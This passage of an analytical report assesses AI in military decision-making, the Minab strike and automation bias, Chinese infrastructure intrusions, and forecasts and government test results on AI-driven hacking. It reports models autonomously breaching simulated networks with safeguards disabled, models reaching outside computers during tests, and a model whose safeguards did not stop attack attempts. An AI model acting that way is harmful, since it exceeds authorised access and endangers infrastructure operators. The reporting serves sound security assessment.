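More recent projects compare models with people or with history. In NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), defence attachés from NATO countries played five turns, covering about 24 hours of an Arctic crisis, against an AI opponent meant to act like Russia. The attachés and separate experts on Russia then judged whether it had done so plausibly. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares the choices of eight models with those of real governments in territorial disputes between 1945 and 2015. Historical comparison is a better test of realism than a game between two models, although the models' training data probably covers the same disputes.

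A simulation can therefore reveal faults in an AI adviser, such as ignoring an opponent's character or changing its advice when someone mentions a deadline. It can't show how likely a government is to go to war, because that also depends on whether officials consult the model, what they ask it, whether they believe the answer and who can overrule them. None of the games between models includes those steps. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) similarly argues that such experiments cannot replace history, expert surveys or experiments with people.

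### Maven and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Newsweek put the number of children killed at about 120.

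American forces were using Maven, a system that can pick out possible targets. It began as a Pentagon project to analyse drone images, and the software company Palantir supplies the current version. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

Bloomberg's investigation relied on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. According to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a strongly partisan newsletter, the officials blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI. The headline goes further than the article, since AI was one of four causes and the Pentagon had published no findings. Newsweek also reports that people had ignored warnings.

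Outlook India's September 2026 article *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports Palantir's reply that there is no evidence its software was at fault. That could be true even if over-reliance on the software contributed to the strike. If a target list still describes a building as a barracks years after it became a school, software that ranks targets from the list may work as its makers intended and still recommend the building. The fault would lie in the old record and with the people who took the recommendation as a sign that somebody had checked it.

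Old records have caused such disasters without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and US officials blamed an outdated map. AI may make this kind of error more dangerous by increasing the number of targets. As a hypothetical example, if an analyst needed an hour to check one target properly, checking 1,000 would take 125 eight-hour shifts. A force that has recently cut its staff and wants to strike them all in a day will be tempted to check less. If 1% of its records, also a hypothetical figure, were dangerously out of date, ten of the 1,000 strikes would hit the wrong place.

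David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said that a human makes the final decision, but that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Neither statement rules out automation bias, because a person who makes the final decision can still trust the machine too much.

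The military began investigating the strike in March and interviewed service members involved, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The article also relays a CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. Members of Congress demanded the investigation's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November. The 2026 threat assessment said that AI had influenced targeting in recent conflicts but did not mention this strike.

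The Pentagon could answer most of the open questions by publishing records that show what Maven displayed about the site, how old the underlying intelligence was, how long the reviewer spent on it, and whether anyone consulted a separate source. Until it does, Minab is credible but not conclusive evidence that over-reliance on AI contributed to a catastrophe, and nobody outside the inquiry can say whether the strike would have gone ahead without AI.

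### What AI can add to a decision

Intelligence analysts made serious mistakes before they had AI. Hughes and colleagues cite the British inquiries into the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which found that key judgements about Iraqi weapons did not properly reflect the limits of the intelligence behind them. AI should therefore, in fairness, be compared with tired analysts who can read only a fraction of the available material.

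The people Hughes and colleagues interviewed wanted AI to search more sources, find patterns that humans miss and check old judgements against what later happened. It could also argue against a draft assessment. One participant warned that failing to use such tools could itself lead to an intelligence failure. Hughes and colleagues also cite decades of research in many fields showing that statistical tools improve human decisions. In a case like Minab, software could flag any target whose latest photograph was several years old, or check new images of listed targets for a playground.

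AI might also give a leader more options by proposing some that advisers had overlooked or were afraid to mention. Rivera and colleagues cite the argument that machines decide less emotionally than people, but they don't treat this as a clear advantage. Payne suggests that fear helped restrain John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In Payne's own games, the models never offered a concession. An adviser that leaves out every form of compromise narrows a leader's options, even if it can produce many military plans.

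Most of these benefits depend on officials knowing how much to trust the output. Hughes and colleagues recommend standard wording for the limits of AI-based intelligence and guidance on when an assessment should mention AI. A final report should make sense to a reader with no technical knowledge, and details of the system should be available on request. Officials should be able to get a short briefing from an expert before making a decision that relies heavily on AI. The government should also accredit the systems, much as it sets standards for other equipment.

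Under their scheme, analysts would reduce many technical measurements to two, a model's accuracy and its past consistency, and combine those into one rating of statistical confidence. The rating would help them choose how to word probabilities in the final assessment. Busy ministers need something this simple, but a single rating can hide the problem in the missile example. "High confidence" in a detector that catches 99% of attacks is very misleading unless the analyst has allowed for how rare attacks are. Telling a minister that "about 1 alarm in 100 is real" would be more useful than giving the system's accuracy.

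Researchers don't yet know which wording works best. In July 2025 a team at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory wrote that it was still unclear how analysts use the uncertainty figures that AI systems give them, or how much those figures affect their trust. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that checking an AI's output by hand can also use up all the time the AI saved. Agencies will have to accept that on important questions AI may improve their answers without saving time.

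### American and Chinese statements on human control

The United States and China have tried to address part of this danger. After Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru in November 2024, the White House said the two leaders had affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment was narrow, but it fairly clearly meant that neither country should let a machine order a nuclear attack.

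Later US and Chinese statements are broader but commit the two countries to less. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios. Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's December 2026 article *The AI arms race has a new front* reports that Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, and that China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

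The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. It would apply to far more weapons than the 2024 commitment, but "involved" is weaker than "control", because even a person who spends five seconds approving a list of targets is involved.

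Such promises deal with machines that act alone, but the more common danger may be people who approve whatever the machine suggests. If Petraeus is right about Minab, that strike met the standard Bessent described. Balis and O'Neill argue in *Trust in AI* that insisting on "meaningful human control" is no longer adequate now that AI is spreading through so many parts of military command. Requiring specific evidence before a strike, such as a recent image and a second independent source, would address over-reliance more directly. Neither government has publicly offered such a rule, and neither could easily check whether the other was following it.

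## Attacks on infrastructure as a way to impede a government's decisions

An enemy can also hamper a government's decisions by disrupting the power, transport and communications that officials depend on. US agencies have warned that China might do this to the United States if war seemed close. They have good evidence that Chinese hackers broke into American infrastructure and kept their access for years, but the evidence that disruption would make American leaders hold back is much weaker. Nobody has shown that AI played a part in either of the best-known campaigns, Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon.

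### How the agencies describe the aim

In its 2025 threat assessment, ODNI said that if Beijing attacked American infrastructure just before a war, it would aim to deter US military action by "impeding U.S. decision-making", causing panic and interfering with the deployment of forces.

If communications failed, officials might decide late or with poor information. Panicked voters might press the president to stay out of the war. A breakdown at a port would delay troops even if the president had already ordered them to go. ODNI did not say how an attack would impede decisions or how likely it was to succeed.

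The agencies gave the same purpose in 2023 and 2024. Their wording was firmest in 2023, when they said Beijing "almost certainly would consider" such attacks, and they softened it in each of the next two editions. Two months after the 2025 assessment, Jeffrey Kruse, then head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, was much firmer, telling Congress in *2025 Worldwide Threat Assessment* (Kruse, 2025) that China "probably would use its access" to attack infrastructure if it viewed a major conflict as imminent. He was speaking for one agency, and about China carrying out an attack rather than considering one.

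If "probably" has its official meaning here, the chance of an attack is 55 to 80% once Beijing thinks war is about to begin. If the chance of that in a given year were 5%, an invented figure, the yearly chance of an attack for this reason would be about 3 to 4%. In 2026 ODNI judged that Chinese leaders did not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027, which makes one likely cause of such a war less immediate.

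ODNI also dropped the sentence about impeding decisions from its 2026 passages on China and cyberattacks. It wrote instead that if the United States intervened in a war over Taiwan, Chinese cyberattacks would probably cause "significant but recoverable disruptions" to American transport. This forecast concerns the movement of people and goods after American leaders have decided to fight.

### Pre-positioning, espionage and sabotage

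Pre-positioning means gaining hidden access in peacetime for later disruption. It often begins the same way as espionage, with a stolen password or a flaw in a router, but the intruder has a different purpose, and it can end in sabotage.

| Activity | What the intruder wants | Typical behaviour | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Information | Copies messages and files | Salt Typhoon |
| Pre-positioning | The ability to disrupt a service later | Renews stolen passwords and looks for a route to control systems | Volt Typhoon, according to US agencies |
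| Sabotage | Disruption now | Cuts power or wipes computers | Attacks on Ukraine's grid in 2015 and 2016 |

Investigators can see what an intruder does but have to infer why. A spy who copies the plans of a power station may want to build a similar one or learn how to shut it down. An intruder can also change purpose or receive new orders without changing anything on the victim's computers.

### Volt Typhoon

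On 24 May 2023, Microsoft (2023) made public Volt Typhoon, which it described as a Chinese state-sponsored group that had been active since mid-2021 and had targeted infrastructure in Guam and elsewhere in the United States. The targets included utilities, transport, communications, government and education. Guam is an American island in the western Pacific with air and naval bases that US forces would need in a war over Taiwan.

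The cyber agencies of all five Five Eyes countries issued a joint advisory on the same day (Lostri, 2023). The fullest official account came nine months later in CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), which the NSA and the FBI co-wrote. The three agencies, which had helped victims respond to the intrusions, confirmed break-ins mainly in communications, energy, transport and water. They found signs that the hackers had kept access to some networks for at least five years.

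The hackers usually began by studying an organisation's network and its technical staff. They entered through a flaw in a device connected to the internet, such as a router or firewall, and looked for an administrator's password. With it, they could reach the server that manages the organisation's accounts and copy its database of scrambled passwords. They probably unscrambled the passwords on their own computers, and could then log in as ordinary employees.

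The hackers left few traces because they mostly used tools already on the victims' computers, a method called "living off the land". Antivirus software looks for malicious programs, and often there were none to find. The hackers also sent their traffic through hijacked routers in homes and small offices. In some cases they may have avoided using stolen passwords outside working hours, when a login would look odd.

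Some victims were small, poorly defended organisations that served larger ones or important places. For example, an attacker might disrupt a naval base without breaking into it by attacking the small utility that supplies its water.

### How the agencies inferred a purpose

In 2023 Microsoft had "moderate confidence" that the Chinese group Volt Typhoon was developing the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis, and it also expected the group to spy. Industrial Cyber's *ODNI’s 2024 Threat Assessment* quotes a judgment that operations that private companies discovered were "probably" meant to pre-position for attacks on infrastructure in Guam. In February 2024 CISA and its American partners had "high confidence" that Volt Typhoon was preparing to disrupt operational technology in several sectors. They did not give a probability that China would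 use the group's access to these systems.

CISA said the hackers' targets and behaviour did not fit ordinary espionage. Security companies observed that after stealing passwords, the hackers became inactive and did not copy other data, but they kept returning for new passwords. They probably copied one victim's account database from three servers over four years, and copied another's twice in nine months.

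The hackers also tried manufacturers' default passwords on some operational technology, the systems that control machinery. In certain cases they had stolen passwords that would have let them in. CISA thought such access could let them interfere with server-room cooling or with energy and water controls. In one confirmed case they reached a control system and could have moved to a second.

The case that Volt Typhoon was pre-positioning for an attack is therefore strong, especially at water utilities, which hold little information that would justify five years of effort. It is weaker for communications companies, which spies would also have reason to target. Preparing an attack also doesn't mean that a government has decided to carry it out. Armed forces prepare many operations that they never use, and The New York Times reported in 2019 that the United States had placed code in Russia's power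 grid. CISA reported no instance in which Volt Typhoon had cut off a service.

China denies responsibility. Its foreign ministry called the 2023 disclosure a disinformation campaign by the Five Eyes and said the evidence was inadequate. In 2024 China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center argued that Volt Typhoon was a ransomware gang, and that US agencies had invented the link with China to get more money from Congress. The agencies published much more about the hackers' behaviour than about how they knew who employed the hackers. But a ransomware gang has to reveal itself to demand payment, so it would have little reason to stay hidden for years.

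The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that, at a private meeting in Geneva the previous December, Chinese officials had come close to admitting the intrusions. American participants took their remarks as linking the hacking to US support for Taiwan. If that account is right, the remarks were probably also a warning. But they were indirect, and the account came from the American side, so the evidence is not conclusive.

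### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon broke into telecommunications companies, and most accounts treat the breaches as espionage. In October 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that the hackers might have accessed the systems that AT&T, Verizon and Lumen maintain for police wiretaps, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. CISA later confirmed the hack and said its targets included Donald Trump, Kamala Harris and JD Vance, who were then candidates in the presidential election.

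A spy inside a telephone network can affect a government's decisions without disrupting anything. If Beijing could listen to American officials discussing how far they would go to defend Taiwan, it could plan accordingly. A sound American decision could then fail because Beijing knew it in advance.

Yuan (2026), a researcher on Chinese technology policy, argues in *Is America’s Cyber Weakness Self-Inflicted?* that China could also use the same access in a crisis to disrupt service, damage public confidence or expose private conversations. Yuan reports that by December 2025 American carriers had not convincingly shown that they had removed the intruders.

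Yuan concludes that the hackers' intent becomes irrelevant when basic defences fail on this scale. That is largely true for a telephone company, which has to remove the hackers whatever they want. But intent matters a great deal to a president, who might reasonably respond to espionage with sanctions and to a planned attack with military preparations.

### The missing names in the 2026 assessment

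ODNI named both campaigns in 2025. BISI's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, an analysis from a British research institute, notes that the 2026 edition mentioned neither and argues that this understated the danger. Montgomery and Yang (2026), in *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong*, also complained that the agencies had hedged on "specific ongoing adversarial cyber operations". A commentary on the website OODA Loop replied that a public strategy document does not need to name particular groups.

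In 2026, ODNI still warned that China and Russia were pre-positioning for attacks on the United States, but it omitted names such as "Volt Typhoon." A general statement about pre-positioning gives readers nothing to check, whereas a search for that name would quickly lead them to CISA's evidence. Secrecy can't explain the omission, because the names had been public for years.

### Would disruption change a decision?

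The argument that cyberattacks could coerce a government depends on three claims:

1. Hackers can turn their access into disruption when they receive the order.
2. The disruption is large enough to matter.
3. Leaders respond by holding back.

Russia's attacks on Ukraine's power grid show that hackers with access to a network can use it to disrupt services. In December 2015, after months inside the networks of three electricity companies, Russian hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers. A year later they cut about a fifth of Kyiv's power. But an attempt in April 2022 failed because defenders found the malicious software in time. Hackers can also lose access when a company changes its passwords or replaces a router.

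An attacker can compensate for such losses by breaking into many places. Suppose hackers have access to 20 utilities, and each foothold has an independent 30% chance of still working when they want to use it. The chance that at least one works is 99.9%, but on average only six will. China could therefore be nearly sure of causing some disruption without being able to count on disrupting a particular port or power station. If the footholds all relied on the same flaw, one software update could remove most of them at once.

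The known attacks have caused fairly small disruptions. The 2015 blackout in Ukraine lasted up to six hours and the one in 2016 about an hour, partly because staff could restore power by hand. Kruse described attacks by a pro-Russian group on American water and energy systems as successful but "low-level". According to ODNI's 2025 assessment, Russian and Iranian attacks on water systems in 2023 had little effect but drew a lot of publicity.

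Public reaction can make a limited attack worse. In 2021 criminals infected the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, a major American fuel supplier, with ransomware. The company shut the pipeline for several days as a precaution, and panic buying emptied many petrol stations in the south-east. An attack on many services at once could do much more harm, but no country has yet tried one against the United States.

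The claim that leaders would hold back has the least support. Ukraine made no known concession after the blackouts of 2015 and 2016, though this is an imperfect test because Russia did not publicly attach a demand to them. Since its full invasion in 2022, Russia has also attacked Ukrainian infrastructure with missiles and drones, which Kruse described as an effort to weaken the country's will to fight. These weapons destroy equipment that can take months to replace, yet Ukraine was still fighting when Kruse wrote, more than three years into the war. If physical destruction did not make Ukraine give in, a blackout of a few hours seems unlikely to do so.

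American leaders might respond differently from Ukraine's, since Ukraine is fighting for its own territory and the United States would be choosing whether to defend somebody else's. Some voters might think defending Taiwan was not worth a week without electricity. But an attack on American homes could persuade people who had wanted to stay out that the country was already at war. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 was meant to keep the American fleet from interfering in Asia, but it brought the United States into the war.

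Hidden access is also awkward to use as a threat. Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan argued in *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (2017) that coercion requires a threat that the target understands and believes. An attacker that proves it can shut down a particular power station also shows the defenders where to look. Vague hints, like those reported from Geneva, protect the access but are easier to dismiss.

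Other research on Ukraine supports these doubts. *Invisible Digital Front* (2019), by Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov, compared the timing of cyberattacks and fighting there and found that the cyberattacks had no measurable effect on the battlefield. Many of the attacks were minor, so the result is weaker evidence about the effects of a major blackout. Lennart Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), which examined Russian operations against Ukraine, argues that hackers have to trade off speed, damage and control, so an operation that does serious damage usually takes longer to prepare and is more likely to go wrong. US agencies acknowledged in 2023 that Russia's cyber activity around the war had fallen short of the pace and impact they had expected.

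China could still gain from an attack that persuaded nobody. If Taiwan's fate depended on the first two weeks of fighting, a five-day delay at the ports that supply American forces might matter more than anything the president said. Hackers also have a better chance of slowing an army than of changing a president's mind. ODNI's 2026 forecast of recoverable disruption to transport fits the aim of delaying American forces well.

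### No known role for AI

Neither Microsoft nor CISA reported any use of AI in Volt Typhoon. Microsoft described "hands-on-keyboard activity", in which people typed commands, adjusted them and tried again. CISA found that some access had lasted at least five years, so those break-ins happened by early 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT's release.

Yuan gives a similarly ordinary explanation for Salt Typhoon: old equipment, weak passwords and flaws in Cisco routers that had gone unpatched for seven years. Hackers in either campaign may have used AI for jobs that leave no trace on a victim's network, such as translating stolen documents, but nobody has published evidence that they did.

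The two campaigns are therefore evidence of Chinese hacking and weak American defences, and shouldn't be counted as evidence of a threat from AI. AI might help hackers find flaws or study a network faster, but these intruders had years to do that work and did it without AI.

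## Forecasts of what AI would add to cyberattacks

Volt Typhoon's hackers worked by hand. In 2024 and 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) forecast that AI would make familiar kinds of hacking faster and more common, but that skilled people would still have to run the most advanced attacks. The first forecast has been fairly accurate, but the second underestimated AI, because by November 2026 two AI models could break into a well-protected simulated company network without human help. There is much less evidence that AI can disrupt power or water supplies.

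### The stages of an intrusion

An intruder usually begins by choosing a target and learning about its staff and computers. The intruder then looks for a way in, such as a flaw in the target's software or an employee who can be tricked into giving up a password. The first computer the intruder reaches is often unimportant, so they have to move through the network to more valuable ones before stealing data or disrupting a service.

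The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, estimated how much AI would help at most of these stages over the next two years. It rated the help, from least to most, as "minimal uplift", "moderate uplift", "uplift" or "significant uplift".

| Stage | Highly capable states | Novice criminals and activists |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Moderate | Uplift |
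| Finding flaws and writing malicious software | "Realistic possibility" of uplift | Moderate, from a low base |
| Gaining entry through deception or passwords | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
| Moving inside the network | Minimal | None |
| Copying data out | Uplift | Uplift |
| Causing physical effects | Not ranked | Not ranked |

The analysts expected AI to help most with deception, because language models can write a convincing email without the spelling mistakes that often reveal a fraud. AI could also help thieves pick out the most valuable files. Finding flaws and moving inside a network would still depend on human expertise, so any benefit there would go mainly to hackers who were already skilled.

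By May 2025, the emphasis had changed to software flaws. NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* said the most significant development would "highly likely" be AI that helps to find and exploit them.

### Why physical effects are harder

A data thief has succeeded once the files are copied, and a method that works at one company will often work at another because offices use similar software. An intruder who wants to stop a pump has to get from the office network to the control system, which operators often keep separate, and then work out what each controller does in that plant. That information may exist only in the operator's own documents. Safety equipment may shut the process down before anything breaks, and staff can sometimes take over by hand, as they did in Ukraine.

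Attackers also find it difficult to practice. Someone stealing data can try again after failing to open a file, but a clumsy command to a turbine may set off an alarm and end months of hidden access.

Attackers who don't need a precise physical effect have an easier job, as the attack on Colonial Pipeline's office computers showed. So even AI that helps only with ordinary hacking could help them interrupt a vital service.

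### What the agencies forecast

British analysts use a different probability scale from the Americans. On the British scale, "unlikely" means 25 to 35%, "realistic possibility" 40 to 50%, "likely" 55 to 75%, "highly likely" 80 to 90%, and "almost certain" at least 95%.

In January 2024 the NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years, mainly by improving existing methods. It thought more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025. The analysts assumed there would be no major breakthrough in AI and said this assumption needed regular review.

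The NCSC's 2025 forecast covered the period to 2027. Pat McFadden, the minister who presented it, called it a declassified intelligence assessment, according to Tech Monitor. The time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use by attackers had already shrunk to days, and the NCSC thought AI would almost certainly shorten it further. It said this was "highly likely" to increase the threat to infrastructure, particularly to poorly secured operational technology. It also saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers if defences lagged.

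They judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely" by 2027 and said skilled people would have to stay involved. But they also warned that technical surprise was likely.

The leaders of the Five Eyes cyber agencies used no probability words in their statement of 22 June 2026. They expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and added, "The timeline is not years, it is months." This forecast is vague because they did not say whether models would gain new abilities within months or attackers would be using them by then.

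CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* interpreted the statement as a prediction that advanced hacking abilities would become widely available to the public within the year, though the leaders did not write that. CyberScoop also noted that the leaders cited no secret sources and that outside experts had been giving similar warnings for months.

### What government tests found

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on short hacking tasks and on "ranges", simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute had 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level tasks and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview passed 68.6%. Two slightly older models passed about half.

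AISI also measures models by how long the tasks they can do would take a human expert. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could do 16-minute tasks with 80% reliability. It had calculated in February 2026 that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take nearly two years. About seven months after Sonnet 4.5 came out, Mythos Preview solved all six tasks in the set that would take an expert more than eight hours. Six tasks are a small sample, and most of the times in the full set are experts' estimates rather than measurements, but those problems can't easily explain such a large jump.

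Ranges are a better test of a whole intrusion.

| Range | What it simulates | Results |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network | Mythos Preview 6 of 10; GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | A 7-step attack on an industrial control system | Mythos Preview 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | An attack on a company network with stronger security | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11 completed runs; GPT-5.6 Sol none |

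Mythos Preview solved the industrial range half as often as the office one, even though the industrial range had far fewer steps. That fits the view that physical effects are harder to achieve, but with only ten attempts at each range, the difference could be chance. Even a 30% success rate would give an attacker an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, if the attempts were independent. A real plant's staff might notice the first failure, but nobody was monitoring these two ranges.

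AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a harder test. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy had no route planted by its designers for the models to find. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that Zero Energy took five months to build and that the NCSC reviewed its design. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

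Twelve successes in twelve attempts imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% on this network, but they don't establish a rate for other networks. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was defending the network and that a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start.

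Models have also got into real systems by accident. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached outside computers during security tests in the summer of 2026. In most cases they used basic methods, such as using exposed passwords. These accidents show that some real organisations are easier to break into than a government test range.

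### How soon attackers get the same abilities

A company can block hackers from using a model it hosts, but it can't recall an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the original safeguards. The delay before open models catch up with closed ones gives defenders some warning. AISI estimated that delay at six to ten months for most of 2025 and at four to seven months in July 2026.

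That month AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the range once in ten attempts. In a separate test on 41 known flaws in browser software, it never produced an attack that took full control, while the best models averaged 20. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

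With Moonshot AI's next model, open models became more capable but stayed about as far behind the best closed ones. The company released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it roughly matched an Anthropic model from June on three new ranges, though neither model completed the hardest one. If the gap stays at four to seven months, an open model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, would appear between about March and June 2027. This forecast extrapolates from a short record, and the July estimate covered progress only up to February 2026.

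### How the forecasts compare with events

| Forecast | Probability given | Situation in December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024: more attacks with more impact by early 2026 | Almost certain | Attackers were using AI, but no count isolates its effect | Probably borne out |
| 2024: advanced uses before 2025 | Unlikely | No known case from that period | Borne out |
| 2024: AI gives minimal or no help with moving inside networks | None | Hackers used it for this in 2025 | Missed |
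| 2025: more groups gain AI hacking tools by 2027 | Highly likely | Criminals and state groups use them | Borne out |
| 2025: attackers exploit disclosed flaws sooner | Almost certain | Agencies report this without figures | Probably borne out |
| 2025: critical systems become more vulnerable if defences lag | Realistic possibility | No public measure | Too early to say |
| 2025: fully automated advanced attacks by 2027 | Unlikely | Models managed them in tests | Missed on ability; too early on real attacks |
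| June 2026: AI transforms attack and defence within months | None | Large gains in tests; attacks still use old weaknesses | Borne out on ability; too early on real attacks |

The most accurate forecasts were often the easiest to get right. Hackers were always very likely to find some use for a popular new technology. The NCSC suggested in 2024 that growth in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would show that hackers were using AI effectively, but all three can grow for other reasons, such as higher ransom payments.

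The NCSC's 2024 forecast was less accurate about what AI would not do. In November 2025, about ten weeks before the forecast period ended, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its model for most of an espionage campaign, including movement inside victims' networks.

The forecast on automation may have been reasonable even though it missed. "Unlikely" allowed a 25 to 35% chance that advanced automated attacks would appear, and about three in ten events correctly described that way will happen. The automated attacks reported so far also rely on known weaknesses, so they hardly count as advanced. But a company director who took the forecast to mean that human skill would limit attackers until 2027 would have had too little time to prepare.

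The first evidence of a change in real attacks came in late 2026. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining automated hacking frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC said they were not exploiting new kinds of weakness, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. This is close to its original forecast that AI would make familiar attacks faster.

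The agency has since extended its forecasts to 2028. It thinks criminals are "highly likely" to use AI-powered malicious software in a ransomware attack on British infrastructure by then, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). It also expects China and Russia to use AI routinely in their cyber operations. It is too early to judge either forecast. The first would come true even if the ransomware hit only a power company's billing office and caused no blackout.

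### Why faster attacks matter

Faster attacks can do more damage even if they are no more sophisticated. When a software maker publishes a fix, or patch, attackers can learn about the flaw from it, and customers remain exposed until they install it. For example, if organisations install a patch at an even rate over 30 days, the share still exposed on day *d* is (30 − *d*) ÷ 30.

If attackers need 20 days to work out how to use the flaw, 33% of systems are still exposed when the attacks begin. If AI cuts that time to two days, 93% are still exposed.

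Attackers also have longer to reach each exposed system. On average, a system is exposed to a working attack for (30 − *d*)² ÷ 60 days, which comes to 1.7 days in the slow case and 13.1 in the fast one. That is almost eight times as long, with the same flaw and the same patch. To get the exposed share on day two down to 33%, organisations would have to finish patching in three days instead of 30.

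Real patching times vary more. Well-run companies may finish in a day, while some old machines never get the patch. Operational technology is particularly slow to patch because a waterworks, for example, may have to test a patch carefully and wait for a planned shutdown before installing it. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to patch within hours and expose less to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Disconnecting equipment from the internet is more practical for a plant that can't patch that quickly.

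### Which side gains first

AI can also help defenders find flaws. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November 2026 that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. In a British government project called DROMOS, AI found "hundreds of potential security issues" in government systems, some of them critical. Anthropic and OpenAI have given selected defenders early access to powerful models so they can find flaws before attackers do.

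Software makers seem to have benefited first. They issued patches at record rates after the Five Eyes statement, and Martin reported in early November that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported more AI-assisted attacks. Both findings can be right, since some hackers may have switched to AI for attacks they would otherwise have carried out by hand. But patches only work once installed, so organisations that are slow to install them may be worse off when software makers find more flaws.

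Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects attackers to gain more than defenders in the short term. An attacker's AI gets a clear signal when a break-in works and can keep trying until it does. A defender's AI often can't tell whether it has succeeded, and its mistakes affect live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. A person therefore has to weigh each action. That argument is particularly strong for power and water systems, where an unnecessary shutdown could do as much harm as an intruder.

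In its 2026 annual review, the NCSC nevertheless concluded that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they own their systems and can monitor and change them. That conclusion depends on investment that many organisations have not yet made, while Chismon's argument is about what AI can safely do now. The government has allocated £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national network of defensive AI agents, but Chismon says such systems are not ready to rely on. For now, attackers' tools make so much noise on a network that they are easy to detect, but the NCSC warned that future versions may be quieter.

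## Attacks on infrastructure in which AI was used

By the end of November 2026, Swiss and American authorities had dealt with attacks on infrastructure operators in which hackers used AI agents. No one has shown that AI caused a blackout, a loss of water or any other physical outage in any of the cases examined here. The hackers mostly stole data or prepared for later operations, and it is often unclear how much difference AI made.

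### Three questions to ask about each case

An "AI attack" may mean that a spy let a model run most of a break-in, or that a criminal asked a chatbot to tidy up some code. Three questions help to tell such cases apart:

1. How do investigators know that AI was involved?
2. Which parts of the attack did AI carry out?
3. Would the attack have happened without it?

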